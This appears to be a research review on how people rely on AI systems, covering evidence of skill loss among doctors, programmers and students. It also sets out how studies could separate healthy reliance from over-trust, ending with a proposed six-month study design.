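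No experiment appears to have tested whether good coding help makes people trust the same system's medical advice. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) cites a comparison of healthcare, finance and law in which the factors that mattered most for trust in AI differed by field. It also notes that earlier research has not established whether people react the same way to the same failure in different fields.

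When people move from asking an AI system for advice to letting it act, they have more to judge. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, points out that when an agent sends an email, its user has to judge whether it should have sent anything, as well as whether the email is correct. Even after months of accurate answers, a user has little evidence about whether the agent will refrain from acting when it should.

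No study has directly tested whether an evening of friendly conversation makes people believe a chatbot's factual claims the next morning. Liao and Sundar showed that a conversational style made false health claims more credible, but the style and the claim came in the same answer. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) comes closer because it asked people whether they trusted an AI's information to be correct. It also had them play a game in which they could send the AI points, which then tripled, and the AI could return some. The game measures whether people expect fair treatment from an AI, not whether they expect accurate facts. The effects of humanlike design on trust varied around the world, so friendliness may not always raise trust in facts.

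Researchers could test whether using a warm AI companion makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. They could randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral companion for several weeks, then have the same system give everyone identical factual answers, some of them wrong, and compare how many of the wrong answers each group accepted.

### How losing a skill distorts trust

Suppose Irene's assistant writes to German guests, and 10 per cent of its letters contain a mistake. At first her German is good and she finds 80 per cent of these mistakes, or 8 in every 100 letters. After a few years without writing any German, she finds only 40 per cent, or 4 in every 100. The assistant seems to make half as many mistakes, but only because her German has got worse.

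Losing the skill also makes checking less worthwhile. A check takes 3 minutes, and catching a mistake saves 100. If she catches 80 per cent of mistakes, the checking rule favours checking when more than 3.75 per cent of letters are wrong. If she catches only 40 per cent, that threshold doubles to 7.5 per cent. If she then reads fewer letters, she gets even less practice.

She may not notice the decline, because her work still looks good. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than after it was removed, so people shouldn't judge their own ability by work they did with AI. After the AI was removed, those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This difference doesn't show that the AI harmed anyone's skill, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for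 help.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

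Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors in each study found at least one growth.

| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
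| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not in the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The 6-point fall in Poland is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when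 they used AI.

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group after the AI was removed. Among the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom performed only a few examinations in the last phase.

The Norwegian trial followed doctors through planned phases, which makes it the better guide to what happens after AI is withdrawn, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. In an earlier trial described by Sánchez, AI helped most with detecting adenomas of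 5 mm or less, so doctors might stop looking for growths of this size.

AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could explain the difference.

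### Learning with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

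According to Anthropic's summary, the gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code). Debugging is the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI that writes code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners did.

Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it do all the work averaged 39 per cent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, close to the score of those without AI. These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener learners.

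*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar gap in memory. Straight after a session, 85 per cent of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task, and recalling a line does not show that a student understands it.

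The largest experiments used school mathematics. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the rest. The true difference is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since the AI could solve the problems for them.

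A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap was smaller, at 71 against 77 per cent, but still statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The two groups had scored about the same on the earlier test, but they had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

The people who had asked the chatbot for answers missed the practice that the others had just had on a series of problems, and ten minutes with a chatbot could hardly have made adults forget fractions. Liu and colleagues also think that instant answers make people less willing to persist. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent for the rest, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Pay didn't depend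 on right answers in either experiment, so people may try harder when something is at stake.

### When losing a skill does no harm

People have let reliable tools replace many of their skills without regret. Few can still work out a square root by hand, but this rarely matters because calculators are so dependable. Keeping up an obsolete skill also takes time that could be spent learning a useful one. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They expect low-level code writing, such as remembering the exact form of a command, to matter less as AI tools spread, and they left it out of their quiz.

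The argument is strongest when the tool is nearly always right and available, and when people can check its work without the lost skill. Irene can forget how to phrase a booking confirmation in German as long as she can compare the dates and prices with her calendar. The argument is weakest for skills like debugging, which people need to notice that the tool has failed. People could do without even these skills if an AI made so few mistakes that a human check added nothing, but the user would need good evidence of that from someone else.

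In colonoscopy, whether AI benefits patients overall can depend on how often it is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 points. Suppose that using AI also makes doctors 6 points worse when it is off. If the 8 points are added to their original skill, patients benefit overall as long as the AI is on for more than 43 per cent of examinations. If the 8 points are added to their reduced skill, doctors with AI are only 2 points better than they were originally, and the AI has to be on for more than 75 per cent of examinations. The second case is plausible because Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors using it with doctors whose skill it had already reduced.

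A clinic that used AI for every examination would pass either test, but it would no longer see how its doctors performed without AI. It might discover a decline in that performance only when the system failed. The Polish centres could detect a decline because their AI was off on some days.

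## What a study must measure to tell healthy reliance from over-trust

Dora and Felix are bookkeepers at different firms who use the same AI system to enter invoices in the accounts. Last month each of them reviewed 100 entries and accepted 97. Dora's firm buys from domestic suppliers, and the system gets 1 per cent of their invoices wrong. Felix's firm buys from foreign suppliers, and the system gets 15 per cent of their invoices wrong, usually by misreading a currency or a tax rate. If 15 of Felix's entries were wrong, he accepted at least 12 of them. Dora probably accepted at most one wrong entry.

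A log of what they accepted isn't enough to distinguish them or to explain why Felix let so many errors through. He may think the system is nearly always right. He may know how often it errs but have no time to check, or he may check every entry and fail to recognise the errors. Only the first explanation, a false belief about the system's accuracy, would be over-trust. A study needs several kinds of data to determine which explanation is true.

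### How reliable the system is

To measure reliability, researchers can draw a random sample of the system's outputs, sort them by type of case and have an expert mark them. Lijo recommends that the expert mark finished work without knowing whether the person had AI help. This audit tests whether people accept nearly everything because nearly everything is right. The results can mislead if the categories are too broad. For example, if the two firms send equal numbers of invoices, the system's overall error rate is 8 per cent, which would make Dora look too trusting.

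Using an AI model to grade work is risky. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models grading clinical notes were poor at noticing what the notes left out, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested fixed this.

For agents, a success rate is not enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their measure of consistent results is the average, over all tasks, of:

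(2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed

Two agents can have the same 80 per cent success rate but differ in consistency. If one always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and the other completes each task 80 per cent of the time, the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but she would have to check everything the second one did. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task only five times, which makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average a consistency score of 0.2 instead of 0.

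Robustness is how well an agent copes with changes such as a reworded instruction or a failed tool, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. Predictability depends on the confidence an agent reports after each task. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. If the ratings are useless, that chance is 50 per cent. Differences in these properties affect how much work is left for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same overall reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the work with one system and 29.6 per cent with the other.

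Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Recent models' reported confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, it distinguished successes from failures no better than earlier models' confidence did. The study used only two sets of tasks, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of work. Still, a higher benchmark score is not by itself a good reason to check an agent less.

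### What the person expects

The most direct way to measure expectations is to ask, "Out of 100 invoices from abroad, how many will the system enter correctly?" If Felix says 99, he expects far too much. If he says 85, his trust is accurate and something else explains the errors he let through.

Participants' estimates of an AI's performance are more useful than their trust ratings, because researchers can't compare a rating of "5 out of 7" with the AI's error rate. Estimates and trust can also change separately. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) suggests that a debugging exercise can improve people's estimates of an AI's performance, and their reliance on it, without directly changing their trust. In the same study, participants who made more accurate decisions also estimated the AI's performance more precisely.

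Asking people questions during a study might make them more careful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found little sign of this, since over-reliance was 34.8 per cent among people who had to report their trust and 37.2 per cent among those who didn't. But a question about errors may prompt more caution than a question about trust, so a study should wait until the end to question some participants.

### What the person would do alone, and what errors cost

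Researchers also need to know how people judge cases without the AI, because both reliance ratios depend on it. Felix, for example, might have misread the same currencies on his own. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer can make them more careful, so it is safer to measure their unaided judgement on a separate set of similar cases. However, this shows only how often a person would have been wrong, not on which invoices.

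To measure the burden of checking and the harm from errors, researchers can time the checks and trace what happens after an error gets through. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error wastes an hour. By the checking rule, checking is worthwhile when more than 4.2 per cent of entries are wrong, so Felix should check and Dora needn't. But if an auditor at Felix's firm rechecks every entry anyway, and an error takes only 5 minutes to fix, checking isn't worthwhile until half the entries are wrong, so Felix would be right not to check. These measurements can mislead when the person who checks doesn't bear the consequences of errors, so the study should record who does.

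A study that doesn't account for the stakes cannot always tell over-trust from indifference. Lijo discusses an experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task chosen because the model did it badly. Consultants with AI worked faster and were wrong more often. Either over-trust or low stakes would explain this. Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate. Higher stakes give participants reason to check more if they expect errors, but little reason if they expect none.

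Lijo tried the second idea with an AI model as the reviewer. When the model's instructions stated a tenth of the true error rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. The same design would show how much of people's checking depends on what they believe about the error rate, though this result isn't evidence about people.

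### Catches and false alarms

Seeded errors show whether people can recognise a mistake when they look for one. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for job applicants in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They count false alarms as well as catches, because counting only catches would reward people for rejecting everything.

Suppose Dora, Felix and a colleague, Hana, each check 100 entries, 20 of them wrong.

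| | Wrong entries rejected, out of 20 | Right entries rejected, out of 80 | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 16 | 4 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Felix | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Hana | 16 | 64 | 0 | −0.84 |

Dora and Felix each accepted 80 entries, and Dora and Hana caught the same number of errors, but only Dora could tell right entries from wrong ones. The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability from their readiness to reject:

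sensitivity = *z*(share of wrong entries rejected) − *z*(share of right entries rejected)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(share of wrong entries rejected) + *z*(share of right entries rejected)]

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is 0.84. Higher sensitivity means someone is better at telling right entries from wrong ones. A higher criterion means she wants stronger evidence before she rejects an entry. The formulas do not work when a share is 0 or 100 per cent, which is common when a test contains few errors. Peh and colleagues therefore add a half to each count and one to each total.

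A person's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes, can change while their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but people who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there than people who worked without AI. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion.

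Seeded errors can mislead researchers about Dora. She has good reason not to check most domestic invoices, so she might miss nearly every error in an unannounced test. That test would measure her habit, so a study also needs one that asks her to check, to measure her skill. The study should judge her habit by the real error rate and the real costs.

### The problem of rare errors

Researchers could wait for real errors instead of seeding them, but people would have to review many more outputs. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, people have to review 10,000 to meet 100 errors. If they catch 50 of these, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 10 points, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Halving the margin would take about 40,000 outputs. An expert would also have to check every output to find the errors that people missed.

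Sharing 10,000 outputs among 200 people makes the work manageable, but each person sees only 50. About 61 per cent of them would see no errors, so researchers would learn something about the group but almost nothing about any individual.

If researchers seed errors in 20 per cent of outputs, 500 outputs contain 100 errors. But people who meet that many errors learn to expect them, and they should. Peh and colleagues give a formula for how much likelier the evidence must be if an output is wrong than if it is right before a person should reject it. If the costs include the benefit of having decided correctly, it is:

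(chance that the output is right ÷ chance that it is wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

Suppose a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The result is 0.2 in the test, where a fifth of outputs are wrong, and 4.95 at work, where one in a hundred is. In the standard model, someone with Dora's sensitivity who followed this rule perfectly would catch 97 per cent of errors in the test and 73 per cent at work. That person's ability and calibration would be the same in both, so researchers can't assume that a catch rate from a test with many planted errors applies to ordinary work.

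Experiments show the same kind of shift. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. A fifth of the images that needed labels showed such cells. Participants also saw images with known answers, which gave them feedback. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms. In an earlier experiment that the paper reanalyses, students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells when a tenth of the images showed them. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, so extra reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem.

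Seeding a study with one kind of error may make participants better at detecting only that kind. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to search for two rare letters among similar shapes. When every extra trial contained the same rare letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. By analogy, participants in a study that seeds only wrong dates may get better at catching wrong dates than they would be at work, but no better at noticing a missing clause.

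Airports have long used seeded errors to test their staff. Many countries require them to project fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags and score screeners on how many they find. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. By their ratings, 34 per cent looked faked or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on a small purse. Staff at the study's airport found 88 per cent of the fake threats, but some may have been easy to spot because they were unrealistic.

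Several remedies would help, although none solves the problem completely:

- **Record checks as well as catches.** Researchers can see whether Dora opens the original invoice even when the entry is right, so 500 ordinary entries give 500 observations. If she opens 40 per cent of the invoices and finds 80 per cent of the errors when she does, she should catch about 32 per cent overall. This assumes that she reads what she opens and isn't already choosing the riskier invoices.
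- **Seed at several low rates.** If separate groups meet errors in 2, 5 and 20 per cent of outputs, researchers can see how the catch rate changes and estimate it for 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, it takes 2,000 outputs to include 100 seeded errors.
- **Reuse real errors.** An audit provides mistakes the system has actually made, including omissions. Asking a model to make mistakes works less well. The model that Peh and colleagues used refused to state falsehoods and sometimes gave the planted error away, so they inserted errors with code after it had replied.
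- **Leave one group unseeded.** If the seeded group opens more invoices than the unseeded one, the seeding has changed the behaviour that the researchers wanted to measure.

### Changing the system's reliability

Felix may say he expects 15 errors in 100 but never act on that expectation. To test whether his trust is warranted, researchers can make the system better or worse without telling him and see whether his reliance changes. They should try both changes, because a person who never trusts the system will look alert when it gets worse but won't rely on it more when it improves.

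Such a test works only if people get feedback. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that had been either always right or always wrong in earlier conversations. When they had learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the AI's record made no reliable difference. If a study gives Felix no feedback, researchers could therefore mistake his lack of information for blind trust.

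*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes comparing each person's performance after the change with their own performance before it. Suppose Dora and Felix both fall to 80 per cent of their earlier level in the first week. Dora recovers to 90 per cent in the second week and 100 per cent in the third and fourth, while Felix stays at 80. They have the same lowest point, but over the month Dora averages 92.5 per cent of her earlier level and Felix averages 80 per cent of his.

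People can score well on this measure by ignoring the AI altogether. In a study of art judgements that Liu reanalysed, people whose performance suffered less from wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so Liu recommends reporting both results. A fall in performance doesn't prove over-trust, because even an ideal user does worse when the AI's advice gets worse. Researchers could tell another group that the advice has got worse and use that group's performance as the standard.

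A fault in a tool can serve as a natural experiment on how people rely on it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a risk-scoring tool that had shown call workers some miscalculated scores. The workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores they saw, apparently because they used other information about each case. If the study had looked only at cases where the tool worked, these workers might have seemed to be following it blindly.

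### Taking the AI away

Testing people during a period without AI shows whether they can still do the work, or at least check it. If Felix can no longer work out a tax rate, lost skill may explain why he misses errors, even if he knows how common they are. Researchers need his results from before he used the system. They also need a comparison group that takes the same tests, because people can improve with practice or lose interest.

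Peh and colleagues suggest a quicker version. After a person hands in her work, they switch off the AI and ask her short questions about it. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes the work, even if the work is wrong. This distinguishes someone who made a mistake from someone who doesn't know what she handed in. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test.

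### Approval on reflection and time with other people

For companionship and some personal advice, researchers have to ask whether people approve of their reliance after thinking it over. Before each person starts using the assistant, researchers should record what she wants from it, since using it may change what she wants. Months later, they can show her how many hours she has spent with it and whom she has seen during that time, and ask whether she would choose the same again. Her answers can mislead if she wants to please the interviewer or has never tried a week without the assistant.

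Researchers can measure displacement with a randomised break like the one Zhao and colleagues used, and compare people's contact with others through diaries or phone records. They should also report how many people refused the break.

### Conversations without a single decision

Dora's decisions are easy to count because she accepts or rejects each entry. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give three reasons this kind of counting works badly for language models. A conversation influences people over many turns, with no clear moment of decision. A long answer can be partly right, and its reader can use one part and reject another. People also use the same system for many purposes, which have different standards of success and sometimes no agreed standard.

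Suppose Irene, the guesthouse owner, asks her assistant for a reply to a guest who complained about noise. She keeps two paragraphs, rewrites the third and offers a refund because the draft suggested one. Neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes this well. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a draft survives in the final text, how a person's reliance changes from turn to turn, and whether the person opens sources. These measures would record more of what Irene did, but the amount of editing is a poor guide to how well she checked the draft. Correcting a date may change only two characters, while rewording a paragraph can change hundreds and still leave a false claim in place.

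They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, immediately when the model gives a fact and perhaps weeks later when it gives advice. By their definition, a person over-relies if she relies on the model and doesn't achieve what she wanted. Following up later is a good idea, but this definition would count bad luck as over-reliance, so outcomes are more useful when averaged over many similar decisions.

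For personal use of AI, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking mood, stress and satisfaction with decisions. They warn that emotional dependence may displace human contact, but their proposed measures don't include this displacement or whether people, on reflection, endorse their reliance.

### Adapting the measures

The table shows how a study could take each measure in the four interaction models.

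| Measure | Answering questions | Personal advice | Agent work | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's reliability | Share of answers right, by subject | Accuracy about facts; reversed-viewpoint test | Success, consistency, predictability and harm, by type of task | Effect on well-being, against a comparison group |
| Person's estimate | "How many of 10 answers on this subject are right?" | "Would it say the same to the other person?" | "If it did this 10 times, how often would it succeed and keep to your limits?" | "How will this affect you over three months?" |
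| Judgement without help | Answers to similar questions | Her own view and wishes, written down beforehand | Similar tasks done by hand | Mood and social life before she starts |
| Costs | Looking it up; acting on a false answer | Asking someone else; a choice that is hard to reverse | Reading the log; repairing damage | Time, money and lost contact |
| Seeded errors | False facts among surprising true ones | A missing risk, in an invented dilemma | Hidden defects and unwanted actions, in a test copy | None, because they could hurt people |
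| Changed reliability | Better and worse answers | More and less flattering versions, in invented dilemmas | Better and worse agents, in a test copy | Only changes that the user knows about |
| After removal | New questions without AI | A new dilemma without AI | Finding a fault without AI | A break of a week or more |
| Approval and displacement | Seldom needed | Regret months later; whom else she asked | Whether she still wants to do the work herself | Approval after a break; time with other people |

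### A six-month study

One study could cover all four models by following 600 adults who use the same assistant for questions, advice, agent work and, if they wish, companionship. Participants would agree at the start that the assistant's reliability might change without notice, and its agents would work on copies of their files during the tests. Separate random draws would assign people to each group.

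| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Participants use no AI. They take tests, keep a diary and write down what they want from the assistant. |
| 3–10 | They use the assistant freely. Researchers audit a sample of its work and ask most participants for estimates. Each participant also reviews five supplied outputs a week. For four fifths of participants, 5 per cent of these contain seeded errors. |
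| 11–16 | For some subjects and agent tasks, a third of participants get a better system, a third get a worse one and a third see no change. Half of those with a changed system are told. Everyone learns whether a random tenth of the outputs were right. |
| 17–20 | Everyone has the original system again. Half of participants see its audited error rates for each kind of task. |
| 21–22 | Half of participants stop using AI. Everyone repeats the tests and the diary. |
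| 26 | Researchers show participants their own records and ask whether they approve of how they have used the assistant. |

Weeks 3 to 10 would provide about 960 seeded errors, enough to estimate the whole group's catch rate to within about 3 percentage points. The margin could be somewhat wider because the same person's results tend to be alike. Each participant would meet only about two of these errors, which is too few to assess individuals. To assess Felix, the researchers would have to give him a longer test.

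Showing people the true error rates is the most informative step because it directly tests whether they would act differently if they knew them. Researchers should decide beforehand what each pattern of results would mean. They should also judge reliance separately for each interaction model, because the same person may trust the assistant's facts too little and its advice too much.

| Verdict | Questions and agent work | Advice and companionship |
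|---|---|---|
| Healthy reliance | Expected and actual error rates fall on the same side of the threshold for checking. People check where it is worthwhile and respond to changes they can notice. | People expect about as much balance or benefit as the tests find. After a break they still approve, and they have lost no contact that they wanted to keep. |
| Over-trust | People expect too few errors, and those who see the true rates check more or delegate less. | People expect more balance or benefit than the tests find, and rely less when they see the results. |
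| Under-trust | People expect too many errors, and those who see the true rates rely more and do better. | People turn down help that benefits similar users, and accept it when they see the results. |
| Undecided | The margins of error are too wide, or people expect the right number of errors but still don't check where it is worthwhile. | People approve but are lonelier than the comparison group, or too many refuse the break. |

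If Felix expected one error in 100 and starts opening foreign invoices when he learns that 15 in 100 are wrong, he had over-trusted the system. If he already knew the error rate and doesn't change what he does, he is over-relying for some other reason. Researchers would then look at his deadlines and at who pays for the errors.
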